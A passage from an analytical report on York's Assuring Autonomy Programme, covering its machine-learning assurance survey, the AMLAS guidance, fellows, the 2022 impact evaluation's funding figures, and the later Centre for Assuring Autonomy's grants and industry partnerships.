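|---|---|---|---|
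| Data management | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate | 11 | Detecting samples that an attacker has planted |
| Model learning | Performs well, robust, reusable, interpretable | 10 | Making sure a reused model has no faults |
| Model verification | Comprehensive, relevant to the setting, comprehensible | 8 | Choosing a useful measure of test coverage |
| Model deployment | Fit for purpose, tolerated by the wider system, adaptable | 6 | Noticing in time that the inputs have changed |

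#### Data the model has never seen

Suppose the camera above the factory bench takes grey pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and each pixel can be any of 256 shades. The model can accept any of 256<sup>65,536</sup> pictures, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Almost all of them are meaningless speckle, so trying to cover them evenly is pointless.

Ashmore and his co-authors therefore picked out three smaller sets of inputs that matter: those the model may receive in normal use, those it may receive when another part of the system fails, and those an attacker may create. A picture taken with a fly on the lens belongs to normal use, while one taken through a cracked lens belongs to failure. They found no satisfactory way to measure how completely a data set covers normal use or attacks. Engineers usually have to create samples for failures artificially, and nobody had a verifiable way to do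 this.

Data can also contain clues that will be missing when the model is in use, a fault called data leakage. If a hospital gives patients with a certain disease distinctive identification numbers, a diagnostic model may learn to recognise the numbers instead of the disease. It will do well in tests and then fail on patients who have not yet been diagnosed. An analyst may notice a suspiciously strong link between the numbers and the diagnosis, but the survey lists detecting and correcting leakage reliably as an unsolved problem.

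Labels are also a problem because two people may label the same picture differently. A person walking along astride a bicycle, for example, could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist.

#### Choosing which mistakes to make

During training, developers often have to trade one kind of error for another. The more readily the camera model reports a person, the fewer people it misses, but the more often the arm slows down for shadows. Existing methods help developers find a good balance, but developers have to choose it before the machine enters service. The factory might want a more cautious model during a crowded shift change than at night, when the building is nearly empty. Ashmore and his co-authors listed as an unsolved problem how to postpone that choice until the machine is running.

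They also warned against judging a model by a single number that is easy to calculate, because it may have little to do with the place where the machine will work.

#### How much testing is enough

Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have run. If a branch has never run, they know where to look next. They learn very little about a neural network this way, because the code for a single artificial neuron is short and the network's behaviour depends on the numbers it has learned.

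Researchers had proposed other measures, based on the data or the structure of the network. According to the survey, nobody had shown what a given level of coverage achieves in practice, so it was impossible to set a threshold. This helps explain why the Body of Knowledge asks for "sufficient" verification without saying how much is enough.

Mathematical proofs had a related problem. When a proof fails, it produces a counterexample, which shows developers that something is wrong but not whether to collect more pictures of kneeling workers or choose another type of model.

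#### After the model enters service

A model's inputs may differ from its training data because the data were poor, a sensor failed, an attacker interfered or the world changed. The survey singles out changes that the model itself causes as especially harmful. For example, workers who notice that the arm slows down for them may start reaching in earlier, and the camera then captures hands in positions absent from the training pictures.

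Most methods detect such a shift only after many new inputs, which may be too late for the first worker. An exception is earlier research by Ashmore and Matthew Hill, whose analysis of the training data may be able to flag a single unusual input. The survey also uses a measure of test coverage that Rob Alexander and others had developed at York, so it includes earlier work from both sides.

A separate safety monitor can overrule a model's mistakes. If it stopped the arm whenever anything moved nearby, it would protect the worker but make the learned model pointless. Ashmore and his co-authors thought it was possible to define a monitor that protects safety, but they did not know how to do so while leaving the model enough freedom to be useful.

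The survey is strongest as an inventory of methods. An engineer can quickly see that many methods help a model perform well, but only two of those listed for deployment help with updating it.

### From the survey to AMLAS

Calinescu and Paterson went on to write AMLAS with Hawkins and three other York colleagues, and Ashmore reviewed the draft. The last four of its six stages have the same names and order as the survey's four stages. AMLAS cites the survey for the four properties of data and for the meaning of "performance" and "robustness". It also reuses the survey's examples of what a robust model should cope with, a flooded road and a failed sensor.

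They also added evidence on some of the gaps. The survey had pointed out that a data set can be unbalanced in features such as age, which is easy to detect but hard to correct. AMLAS gives the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Such a data set could contain suitable numbers of sick and healthy patients and still produce a model that works badly for women.

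AMLAS's discussion of labelling reports a study of a model that detects eye disease. The researchers first measured the model's errors against labels decided by a majority vote of three retinal specialists, then against labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication. The measured errors fell by 30% in relative terms, although the model had not changed. A hospital comparing two products could easily mistake a difference in labels for a difference in quality.

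AMLAS differs from the survey in two main ways. The survey starts from requirements supplied by someone else, whereas AMLAS begins with two stages for working them out. York also ranked the properties of a model. Performance and robustness are compulsory, interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome, and reusability is not included.

Ashmore's contribution is hard to isolate. He and his two co-authors on the survey state that they contributed equally, and their names are in alphabetical order. York might also have produced a similar survey without him, though it would have had to find his earlier research in the literature or do without it.

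### Burton and Gauerhof

Burton worked on safety arguments for automated driving. His clearest influence on AMLAS is the idea of a "semantic gap". Hawkins and colleagues cite *Mind the gaps* for this idea. Burton wrote that paper with McDermid, Ibrahim Habli, Tom Lawton and two others.

The gap is between what people want from a machine and what they manage to write down. It is very hard to write a credible set of requirements for driving on an open road, let alone a complete one. When a computer replaces the driver, engineers have to settle many questions in advance that society used to leave to a responsible person.

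Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Bosch, worked on the same gap in a specific case. She, Y. Hagiwara and four of the people who later wrote AMLAS studied how to assure a pedestrian detector at a crossing, and presented their paper at a computer safety conference in 2020. The running example in AMLAS comes from that paper. York could therefore try turning a safety requirement into measurable ones with an engineer from the car industry before advising others to do the same.

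Gauerhof then reviewed the draft of AMLAS and introduced the method to some Bosch staff in two workshops. Her fellowship is the best example of ideas passing in both directions. The workshops do not establish, however, that Bosch changed how it builds or approves its detectors.

### Fellows from healthcare

Tom Lawton is an intensive care consultant and heads clinical AI at Bradford's teaching hospitals. He worked with York researchers on a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator, and on designing a sepsis treatment system around safety.

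He also co-wrote a 2020 paper on building an assurance case for the epidemiological models that informed decisions about COVID-19. The paper extended the safety case beyond machines. An epidemiological model cannot injure anyone directly, but a government that relies on a bad one may close schools needlessly or leave them open too long.

Lawton's experience is also relevant to how AMLAS treats risk thresholds. A doctor can judge how much risk is tolerable for an individual patient, but the developers of a machine-learned system usually have to set a threshold while designing it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a paper by Habli, Lawton and Zoe Porter on this point, and expect clinicians and developers to work out the threshold together over several rounds.

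Mark Sujan, the safety consultant from Warwick, contributed research on human factors, including work that AMLAS cites on people's tendency to trust automation too much. He was also involved in the SAM healthcare project, so fellowships and project grants sometimes supported the same line of work. Farah Magrabi, a professor of health informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney, reviewed the AMLAS draft. York also links her fellowship to research papers, but the review is her most visible contribution to its guidance.

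### Exchange without trade secrets

Nine of the ten outsiders who reviewed AMLAS were Programme Fellows, the exception being Sean White of NHS Digital. Four of the ten had a background in the car industry, at Bosch, Argo AI or Jaguar Land Rover. Three worked in health, two at Dstl and one at CACI. A demonstrator project needs a machine to study and partners willing to let others examine it. That group would have been hard to assemble for one, because carmakers have good reason to keep prototypes away from their rivals.

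A fellow could contribute without showing anyone a product. Every company developing driverless cars has to detect pedestrians at crossings, so Gauerhof could help York specify the task without revealing how well Bosch's detector performed. Doctors and defence scientists could comment on the same text, because questions about labels and missing data also arise in their work.

This way of working also limited what York could learn. Companies' records of their own failures and the thresholds they use to approve products would be especially useful for safety guidance, but these are what companies are least likely to share. That may be one reason the accuracy figure in AMLAS is only an illustration.

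It is unclear how much the fellows learned from one another. Hawkins and colleagues thank the reviewers for their feedback but do not describe any discussion among them. If each reviewer sent comments only to York, the fellows saw the finished text but not the comments York received from rival companies and different industries.

The evidence that fellows' employers benefited is even weaker, and most of it is the fellows' own testimony. Burton said he could transfer York's research into his daily work, but he gave no example. Ashmore praised the Programme for being pragmatic without losing its theoretical basis. York published these remarks on pages inviting people to apply, so it was unlikely to quote a disappointed fellow. The joint papers and the acknowledgements in AMLAS are better evidence, but they mostly show what York gained.

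York has since aimed the scheme more directly at people who could put its research to use. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy Fellowships* offers four places a year to people who work in policy, regulation, certification, approval, development or deployment. Suggested tasks include reviewing regulations and writing briefing papers. Applicants must explain how they and the Centre would benefit, and must work for a non-academic organisation, which would have excluded at least eight of the original 19.

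## The 2022 evaluation and its figures

In September 2022, with just over a year of the Programme left, York brought in two outside consultants, Paul Rhodes and Alan Graver, to assess what the Programme had achieved. They worked until November, preparing 13 case studies, surveying people connected with the Programme, meeting its staff and attending workshops. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *We are Assuring Autonomy* dates the published review to December 2022 and calls the evaluators independent.

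The consultants were independent in that they came from outside, but the Programme had commissioned them. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *AAIP Impact Report 2022* (2022) presents the study as research that "we undertook". The University of York calls the published document a "short review of our emerging impact" based on the consultants' work, so readers see York's version of their findings. The document also has profiles of lead researchers, lessons for the next phase and a vision for the following five years. The Programme was about to enter its final year, and a favourable review would have been useful to anyone asking for a second grant.

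### Downloads, training and papers

Rhodes and Graver's main figures measure very different things.

| Figure in 2022 | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,200 downloads in 29 countries | Copies of guidance taken from York's site | Whether anyone used them |
| Over 500 people trained on AMLAS | People who received training | Whether they went on to build a safety case |
| 178 papers, over 2,000 citations | Academic output and attention | Whether engineers changed their practice |
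| £41.6 million leveraged by the Programme | Other funders' money linked to the grant | How much would have come anyway |
| £14 million leveraged by its projects | Other funders' money linked to the demonstrators | The same |

AMLAS had been out for 21 months when the evaluators finished, so 1,200 downloads is fewer than 60 a month. That may be a good number for a technical manual, since few people write safety cases for learned components. But the number of readers could be higher or lower than the number of downloads, because one engineer may download the file several times and another may share a copy with her department, as the licence allows. People could also read AMLAS on York's interactive site without downloading it.

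The count of 29 countries may be too low. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *SACE PDF download* page asks visitors for their details but lets them skip the form. If York collected its 2022 data in the same way, the count includes only the countries of people who filled in the form, and any breakdown by industry would also leave out everyone who skipped it.

The training figure is more informative, because taking a course requires more effort than clicking a link. York's final total of over 1,000 people covers training on machine learning, AI and autonomous systems generally, so it doesn't show that the number trained on AMLAS doubled in the last year.

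Rhodes and Graver reported 178 papers in 2022, but the University of York gives only 169 peer-reviewed papers for the full six years. The most likely explanation is that the earlier figure included reports or preprints that were not peer-reviewed. York may also have removed papers only loosely connected to the Programme.

Two thousand citations across 178 papers is an average of about 11 each. Probably few of the papers are close to that average, because citations tend to concentrate on a handful, and a broad survey such as *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* usually attracts more than a study of one robot. Some of the citations will also come from York researchers citing their own earlier work.

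York's final list includes contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications, and to government white papers. These contributions are fewer than the citations but count for more, because outsiders had to accept them, while an author can cite a paper without having read it closely.

### Leveraged money

"Leveraged funding" is money from other sources that a programme says its grant helped to bring in. If the two totals do not overlap, the Programme and its projects brought in £55.6 million, more than four and a half times the Programme's £12 million cost. Funders like such figures because they suggest that a grant supported work worth several times its value.

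The word "helped" could cover anything from a company that paid for a project only because the Foundation agreed to share the cost to one that would have paid anyway. Both add the same amount to the total. The second case is quite likely for the demonstrator projects, which built on existing work. TIGARS, for instance, had another funder besides the Programme, and either funder could describe the other's share as leveraged.

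### The building

The largest investment that York has linked to the grant is the Institute for Safe Autonomy, a building on its eastern campus. The University of York announced it in July 2019, about 18 months after the Programme began, in *York to establish new £35m research facility for safety of robotics*. The UK Research Partnership Investment Fund, a government scheme, gave £10.5 million, and industrial and philanthropic partners were to provide the other £24.5 million.

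If the evaluators counted the building's full £35 million cost, everything else the Programme leveraged came to £6.6 million. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of that £35 million was spent because of the grant.

O'Brien, Hutton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of the UK Research Partnership Investment Fund* that the government fund offered between £10 million and £50 million per project, provided that the university raised twice as much from outside the public sector. York therefore needed at least £21 million to qualify for its £10.5 million.

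The Foundation is a charity, so the £24.5 million could include its money. York announced that the Foundation's £10 million would be "part of the Initiative", and the University of York (2024) later called the Foundation "a keystone funding partner". Neither phrase makes clear whether the £24.5 million included the £10 million, which changes the calculation.

| | Foundation's £10 million included in the match | Not included |
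|---|---|---|
| Match from everyone else | £14.5 million | £24.5 million |
| Match required | £21 million | £21 million |
| Could York have qualified without the Foundation? | No, £6.5 million short | Yes |
| Most that the grant could have leveraged | £25 million | £35 million |

In the first case the grant was probably decisive. Without it, the remaining £14.5 million would have supported a government request for only £7.25 million, which is below the fund's minimum, so York would have needed another donor. But the Foundation's £10 million would then be part of the building's £35 million, and York could not count it as money the grant had leveraged. In the second case York could claim a larger sum, but with much less reason to think that the grant produced it.

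The first case is more plausible. The Foundation had supported a facility under the same scheme before. UKRI's *UKRPIF* (2024), a list of funded projects, names it as a co-investor in a structural integrity research centre led by Brunel University and managed by TWI. The match funding for some other projects on the list seems to have included money for research as well as construction. A research grant that the Foundation had already promised to York could therefore have helped the university win a building at no further cost to the charity, which would be an achievement and a clever use of the rule.

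Adding up leverage figures is still misleading, because each funder can count the others' money. According to York's announcement, the government scheme had attracted over £2 billion of co-investment from more than 240 businesses, charities and donors. That total presumably includes York's £24.5 million. If the Programme also claims the government's £10.5 million, each is counting the other's contribution as its own result. A company that gave £5 million could equally claim to have leveraged £30 million. Each of the three claims may be reasonable on its own, since the building might not have gone ahead if any one funder had been missing, but together they add up to far more than the building cost.

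The price of the institute also rose, and York described it as a £45 million facility when it launched in February 2024. Repeating the 2022 evaluation with the new figure could add another £10 million to the reported leverage, though some or all of the price increase may have come from higher construction costs.

Much of the building also serves other subjects. York planned it around design, assurance and communications, and it has laboratories for robotics and for quantum communications, which uses the physics of single particles to send messages securely. More than 100 researchers can work there, in fields from physics to philosophy. These groups may well benefit from working near each other, but the grant was for showing that robots are safe, so crediting it with a quantum communications laboratory is odd.

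### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

York also claims to have influenced government research spending elsewhere. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, leads a £33 million programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which began in 2020. Groups called "nodes" do much of the research, each studying one topic, such as resilience.

Helen Niblock, the council's head of regional engagement for the north-east, Yorkshire and the Humber, described York's part in an interview for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *How has the research landscape for safe autonomous systems changed?* Members of the Programme's team talked to the council about the topics of the nodes while it was preparing the business case, and these discussions influenced the new programme's strategy and priorities. The council then held an open competition, and a team led by Calinescu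 won the node on resilience.

This is better evidence than most of the testimony York has published, because Niblock works for the funder and describes specifically how the influence happened. She had no obvious need to flatter York, although her job includes building links with universities in its region. But she doesn't name a topic that the council added, dropped or changed because of York. She also doesn't say how many other groups it consulted, and research councils usually talk to many experts before launching a programme of this size.

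It is also uncertain how much of York's influence came from the Foundation's grant. The conversations took place before the 2020 launch, when the Programme had published little of its practical guidance and AMLAS did not exist. The council was probably drawing on what York's researchers already knew before the grant, so officials might have called them anyway. The grant gave the group more staff, a public name and a reason to think about the whole field, which would have made it a more obvious group to call.

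York can count as leverage only the part of the £33 million that its own researchers received, since most of the money went to other universities. York had to compete for its share, which removes the worst suspicion about a group that helps to design a competition and then enters it. Still, applicants who had discussed the priorities with the funder beforehand would have had an advantage in writing a proposal.

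Public funding for AI was growing quickly in any case. According to Niblock's figures, the council's portfolio of research on AI technologies grew from £56 million in 2016 to £128 million in 2022, and its spending on AI training rose from £31 million to £102 million. A capable group working on AI safety would have expected to win more grants during those years even without a charity's support.

York asked Niblock what would have happened without the Programme. She answered that there was no framework in place and that "I don't know who would have done it". Her answer is some support for York, because she knew the field. Yet more than 80 organisations had answered the Foundation's call in 2017, and several groups, including Adelard, were already working on parts of the problem. Without York the work might have been slower or more scattered, but someone would probably have done it.

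### Testimony without a comparison

Niblock's interview shares a weakness with the evaluation as a whole. Rhodes and Graver relied largely on people who had worked with the Programme, including at Dstl, where Ashmore worked. These people know most about what York did, but they also tend to like York, may hope to work with it again, and cannot easily judge what they would have done without it.

The evaluators had no comparison group that could correct for this. They could have compared the winners with the applicants York had turned down for demonstrator projects. If most of those applicants had done similar safety work with other money, the grants would have made less difference than the winners believed. The comparison would have been imperfect, because York presumably rejected the weaker proposals, but even a few telephone calls would have given some idea of how many had done such work.

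The same problem affects the choice of case studies. A UK government report on evaluating research lists "skewness of impact", where a few projects produce most of the benefit, among the usual difficulties. Studying the best examples may therefore capture most of what a programme achieved, but if the 13 cases were the Programme's best, they don't show what happened to a typical grant or course.

O'Brien and colleagues examined cause more carefully when they evaluated the government's building fund, including the round that paid for York's institute. They devoted a chapter to what would have happened without the fund. Most of the universities they consulted thought their facilities, research quality and partnerships would have been worse or would not have existed. This evidence also comes from people who received money, and O'Brien and colleagues noticed that they were keen to emphasise the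 fund's strengths. But the study will continue until 2027/28, with new data each year, so the researchers can test those first answers.

The plan for that study, published by UKRI (2024), uses "theory-based evaluation" to address attribution. Evaluators first write down each step by which the money is supposed to produce a result, then look for evidence at every step. For AMLAS, an engineer would have to download the guidance, follow it, notice that her training pictures contain hardly any kneeling workers, and collect more. The new model would then have to detect a worker whom the old one would have missed. York's figures cover the download. In a few published cases, such as the emergency braking system and the sepsis model, teams followed the method. The evaluation's headline numbers do not measure the remaining steps.

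Such evidence would have been easier to gather from the start. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* concerns projects that use AI, not research on its safety, but its advice to plan an evaluation as early as possible applies here too. A 2018 survey of how companies assured their learned components would have given York a baseline for 2022, when it could only ask people to recall their earlier practice.

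### How soon safety gains could appear

York can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that effects on safety take time to appear. Standards committees often take years to agree on a text, and companies take longer to apply it. When the evaluators finished, AMLAS was less than two years old and SACE four months old. Few machines designed with either could have been in service long enough to have a safety record. The government report on research evaluation lists delayed effects and the low visibility of research impacts as common problems, and it includes early signals of future impact among the accepted methods. Downloads and training are such signals.

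Accident counts are also a poor measure even when there has been time for accidents to happen. Suppose 100 factories have a robot arm like the one at the bench, and each arm injures a worker once in 20 years on average. That makes five injuries a year. If AMLAS halved the risk, there would be two or three. But even with no improvement, there would be three or fewer injuries by chance in about one year out of four. An evaluator would need many years of records from all 100 factories and would have to know which of them had used AMLAS.

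Some of York's work in 2022 came too late for the evaluation or is hard to express as a number. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme publish 'A Year in Review'*, McDermid reported that the Programme had given tailored training to two regulatory organisations. In December it brought together more than 40 staff from 11 regulatory and standards bodies to look for common problems. If one of those bodies later asks better questions about a company's training data, that could be more useful than several hundred downloads, but it would not appear in York's website statistics.

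These points justify using early signals, but they don't support York's description of its researchers as "the go-to experts" in the safety of autonomous systems. To establish that, somebody would have to ask engineers and regulators with no connection to York whom they consult.

York could test whether AMLAS works without waiting for accidents. It could remove nearly all the wheelchair users from a set of training pictures, then give 40 engineers those pictures and the same pedestrian detector. Half would assess the detector with AMLAS and half with their usual methods, and York would count how many in each group found the gap. The experiment would take a few weeks and cost far less than a demonstrator project.

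## The Centre for Assuring Autonomy since 2024

The Foundation renewed its support without waiting for a test of that kind. Its *Report and financial statements 30 June 2023* (2023) mentions follow-on funding for York in the year to June 2023, the year in which Rhodes and Graver's evaluation appeared. York was to use the money to get the Programme's methods into industry faster, develop skills and build capability in other countries. The Alan Turing Institute, which had also received £10 million after a foresight review, received follow-on funding for the same purposes that year.

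### Five years that became six

The partners had agreed on an initial five years from January 2018, so the Programme was due to end in December 2022, but it continued for another year. The University of York gives no reason in its history of the Programme. The most likely reason is that York had money left, since the university still values the whole six years at £12 million, the sum the partners had announced for five.

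Delays would explain the surplus, since the first outside projects started late and the pandemic later made it harder for researchers to work in hospitals and factories. Extending the Programme also filled the gap before the next phase. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy opened in January 2024, and York announced it on 3 April, according to the Centre's news archive.

### From making methods to applying them

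Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024) explains how the two grants differ. York used the first to produce new knowledge and turn it into frameworks such as AMLAS and SACE. The second is for applying those frameworks to real technology, with the organisations that build and regulate it, and for expanding skills and education.

| | Programme, 2018 to 2023 | Centre, from 2024 |
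|---|---|---|
| Main task | Create guidance | Apply the guidance and teach it |
| Money for outsiders | 26 demonstrator projects, fellows' expenses | Fellowships and some new research |
| Role of companies | Partners in projects York funded | Partners in research that brings York money |
| Sectors | Many, with 11 of 26 projects in health and social care | Many, with priority for shipping, health and social care, and cars |
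| Training | Courses for professionals, one of four strands | Courses for professionals, and bespoke ones for regulators and policymakers |

The biggest change is in who pays whom. The Programme gave perhaps half of the Foundation's first grant to project teams, most of them outside York. According to its home page in November 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy still funds new research, but the largest awards it has announced bring money into the university. A robotics company that could have asked York for up to £500,000 in 2018 is now more likely to sign a research agreement and contribute to York's costs.

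Only three of the 26 demonstrator projects concerned ships, but the Centre now names shipping first among its priorities and held a launch event in London for that industry alone. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* reports that the regulators, insurers, lawyers and ships' pilots who attended named safety assurance, the business case and regulation as the main barriers to autonomous ships, and education and training as the help they most wanted. The attendees probably cared more about safety than the average shipowner does, but their answers suited the Centre, which had just made training a larger part of its work.

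The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers professional courses, workshops and bespoke training for regulators and policymakers. Mark Nicholson, who leads many of the courses, has taught staff from Britain's vehicle, shipping and rail safety bodies, the NHS and the arms maker BAE Systems. Bespoke teaching addresses a weakness of the Body of Knowledge, which had very little guidance for regulators on approving a machine. A teacher can work through the law a particular regulator has to apply, which is hard to do on a website for every industry. However, only those who attend benefit, whereas anybody could read the website. It is unclear how much the Centre earns from courses and advice.

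The Foundation itself commissioned advice from the Centre on a draft code for autonomous ships. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for ships, was drafting the code and planned to adopt a voluntary version in 2024, but many people in the industry doubted that it was ready. The Foundation asked for a quick independent assessment by experts from several industries, and says the findings "helped inform a now recognised need for additional work". York may only have strengthened existing doubts. But the commission made good use of a centre that works across industries, because carmakers and hospitals had met some of the same problems earlier and York had studied them there.

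### How much of the money is new

York and the Foundation both call the Centre a £10 million partnership, which would match the size of the first grant, but the Foundation's accounts suggest that its new contribution is less than half that amount.

| Foundation's awards to York | £ million |
|---|---|
| Year to June 2017 (the first grant) | 10.00 |
| Year to June 2023 | 2.79 |
| Year to June 2024 | 1.20 |
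| Year to June 2025 | None listed |
| **Total** | **13.99** |

Lloyd's Register Foundation values its whole grant for 2017 to 2028 at £13.9 million, very close to this total. The accounts subtract money that a grant holder leaves unspent, so a small underspend could explain the difference. The new money is therefore probably about £3.9 million. If it has to last the five years from 2024 to 2028, York receives about £0.8 million a year, compared with nearly £1.7 million a year during the Programme.

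This is an inference, because the accounts do not give the purpose of either later award. Both are listed under "foundational" work, the Foundation's heading for long-term programmes, which is consistent with the inference. But in 2023 York was also helping the Foundation identify the skills engineers need for new technologies, and some of the money may have paid for that.

The true figure could also be higher. The Foundation normally records a grant in full as soon as it tells the recipient, unless a break clause allows it to withdraw. A larger award with such a clause might appear in the accounts in instalments, and more instalments could follow. The £13.9 million figure makes this less likely, since it is meant to cover the period up to 2028.

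If the Foundation is giving about £4 million, the other £6 million of the Centre's £10 million must come from elsewhere. The university contributed £2 million last time, and it may be giving more now, or counting staff time and the use of its laboratories. Or the £10 million may be the first grant under a new name. The Foundation's descriptions allow both readings. It called the Centre "new" and worth £10 million at the maritime launch, but elsewhere it applies the same figure to the partnership it formed after the robotics review. Neither reading implies that the Foundation has given York £10 million twice.

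The Turing Institute's follow-on awards in the year to June 2023 totalled £3.0 million, so York does not seem to have done unusually badly. The Foundation apparently prefers to spend heavily on establishing a research group and then give less while the group finds other funders.

### Who works there

In August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Our team* page listed 33 staff: four leaders, eight other academics, 18 researchers and three people in management and administration. It also listed 13 research students and six fellows. If a researcher costs about £130,000 a year, the Foundation's new money would pay for six researchers. The rest must depend on the university's own budget and other grants.

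The Centre's leaders all have long connections with York. McDermid is still director. Ibrahim Habli directs the research, and Ana MacIntosh, who managed the delivery of the Programme, is responsible for the Centre's finances and long-term survival. Simon Burton, who was a fellow of the Programme while a manager at Bosch, now holds a chair at York and is the Centre's "Business Lead". He helps companies use its research. A charity had previously paid York to study what companies most needed to know, and part of Burton's job is to find out which companies will now pay for the findings.

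Other outsiders have joined the Centre. Mark Sujan, a former fellow, is now a professor on its academic team. Philippa Ryan is now a senior research fellow at York, in a post named after the Foundation. As an engineer at Adelard, she had publicly disagreed with York, questioning how much mathematical proofs can show about a camera.

### SAINTS

The largest sum connected with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy pays for SAINTS, a doctoral training centre at York whose students research how to keep AI systems safe throughout their working lives. The money comes mainly from public funds. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy values SAINTS at £16.2 million, about four times the Foundation's apparent new contribution.

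UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, announced SAINTS in autumn 2023 as one of 12 doctoral centres sharing £117 million. The average share is just under £10 million, so the university and outside partners may be providing a good part of the £16.2 million. The first students started in the 2024/25 academic year. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* says the work combines AI and safety science with philosophy, law and the social sciences, and that some students will spend time working for regulators or policymakers.

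These placements could be among the most useful parts of the scheme. A student who has spent three years studying how learned models fail could help a regulator see which claims in a company's safety case lack evidence. She would also find out what inspectors have time to read, which is hard to learn at a university.

Companies can join as partners. One is Paige, which makes AI software for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples. Goodpaster (2023) reports that Paige wrote a letter supporting York's bid and will lecture on the safety of AI in diagnosis, on bias and on how to study safety in clinics. In return, Paige meets students it may want to hire and can influence what they learn about products like its own. This exchange is reasonable as long as the students also hear from hospitals that have had trouble with such products. British universities normally publish PhD theses,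 so most of the research should become public.

The Foundation's 2024 accounts present SAINTS as funding that York leveraged as part of the new Centre, although York won it two months before the Centre opened. The Foundation had already awarded its follow-on funding by then, which may have strengthened the bid, but the students will mainly build on methods from the Programme. The case for calling SAINTS a result of the Foundation's money therefore rests more on the first grant than the second. It is still stronger than the case for the £41.6 million in the 2022 evaluation, all of which Lloyd's Register Foundation describes as spending on the Institute for Safe Autonomy.

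### Frontier AI at the wheel

In April 2025 York announced an award from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2025 news* (2025) says the project aims to find out how "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, could be used safely in fully driverless cars. Longterm Wiki, a database whose entries a language model checks, gives the amount as £460,000 and lists Burton and Calinescu among the project's leaders.

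A pedestrian detector trained on labelled pictures can find people, but it can't interpret a police officer's signal to drive in the wrong lane. A general-purpose model, trained on a vast range of text and pictures, may well be able to. It may also describe a police officer who isn't there, or take two seconds to answer when the car has only one. The project therefore concerns a problem that AMLAS was not designed to solve.

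ARIA mainly obtains knowledge from the project, not a product of its own. The two company partnerships that followed are different.

### DNV and a rival's money

DNV competes with Lloyd's Register Group to inspect and certify ships. In 2025 it signed a four-year, £750,000 agreement with the Centre. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* explains that York will identify what AI-based navigation systems must do to be safe, turn those requirements into patterns for safety cases, and then try the patterns on example systems. Habli leads the York team, with Paterson and Ryan, and the agreement supports two PhD students in SAINTS.

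An argument pattern for a ship could resemble one for a car at a pedestrian crossing. The system must detect a small boat far enough away for the ship to turn or stop, and the team must show that the training data contain enough small boats. But a large ship may need kilometres to stop, it has to follow rules about which vessel gives way, and a fishing boat may not appear on radar. DNV's knowledge of conditions at sea complements York's expertise in building the argument.

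DNV will check whether the requirements are practical for ship operators and regulators, so it will learn about the guidance early and have a strong influence on it. If the finished patterns suit the way DNV already assesses ships, its inspectors will have less to learn than its competitors' inspectors. The public will get guidance for maritime professionals, which DNV presents as a "roadmap for industry". It is unclear from the announcement whether DNV will also publish its test results or details of the example systems, which would help outsiders judge whether the patterns work.

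The agreement is good evidence that the Foundation leaves York free to choose its partners. The trustees consider their company's commercial interests and could easily have objected to a centre they fund helping the company's rival, but nothing suggests that they did. Lloyd's Register Group is involved too. Dipali Kuchekar, who develops its products and assurance methods for autonomous ships, is one of the Centre's six fellows, and another, Bernard Twomey, used to be its global head of electro-technical systems. With people from both firms involved, neither can easily use the Centre's maritime work for private advantage.

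### Keysight and its product

Keysight, an American maker of electronic test equipment, announced a collaboration with the Centre on 7 September 2026. The partners will develop ways to test the AI in cars and to produce evidence for safety cases, according to Design & Reuse's *Keysight Collaborates with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, which reproduces the company's announcement. They particularly want to help carmakers meet ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The announcement does not mention a sum.

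Keysight benefits more directly than DNV. It expects the research to inform future versions of its AI Software Integrity Builder, a tool it sells to carmakers. The announcement mentions methods and frameworks for engineers but contains no commitment to publish them. As Burton points out, the Centre's existing frameworks are free to use, but Keysight's customers may have to pay for the new work that builds on them.

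Burton led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, looks for business for the Centre, and speaks for a project that will help a company sell compliance with the specification. Such overlap is common in standards work because few people know enough about a new subject to write the rules, and that knowledge makes Burton valuable to Keysight. But a carmaker reading the Centre's advice on the specification should know about all three roles.

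One of the project's aims is a measurable "safety score". Engineers would like one because York's guidance sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. But if a pedestrian detector scores 94 out of 100, a manager may approve it without asking whether the six lost points all come from failures to detect children. The score would be safer to use if Keysight published how it works, so that others could look for dangerous models that score well.

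These agreements change York's incentives. When the Programme paid Adelard, Adelard could recommend a competitor of York's notation, but a company that pays York can decline to renew if it dislikes the results. The DNV agreement is worth less than £190,000 a year, so the Centre could afford to lose it. The Foundation's contribution is about four times as large and is not tied to anyone's product, so York has less reason to please a sponsor while it lasts.

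### The BIG argument

York published the BIG argument, its main theoretical work since 2024, in March 2025. The argument is a plan for a complete safety case for an AI system, and BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".

- **Balanced.** The safety case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, because improving one can damage another.
- **Integrated.** It joins the social, ethical and technical arguments, so that a reader can trace a broad claim about people down to the evidence about a model.
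- **Grounded.** It keeps to established safety practice, for example by judging a system in the setting where people will use it and by asking for more evidence where the risk is higher.

The argument combines three of York's existing methods, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* names as PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS. PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance) is a method for arguing that using a system is ethically acceptable. It covers who benefits, who bears the risks and whether those people have had a say.

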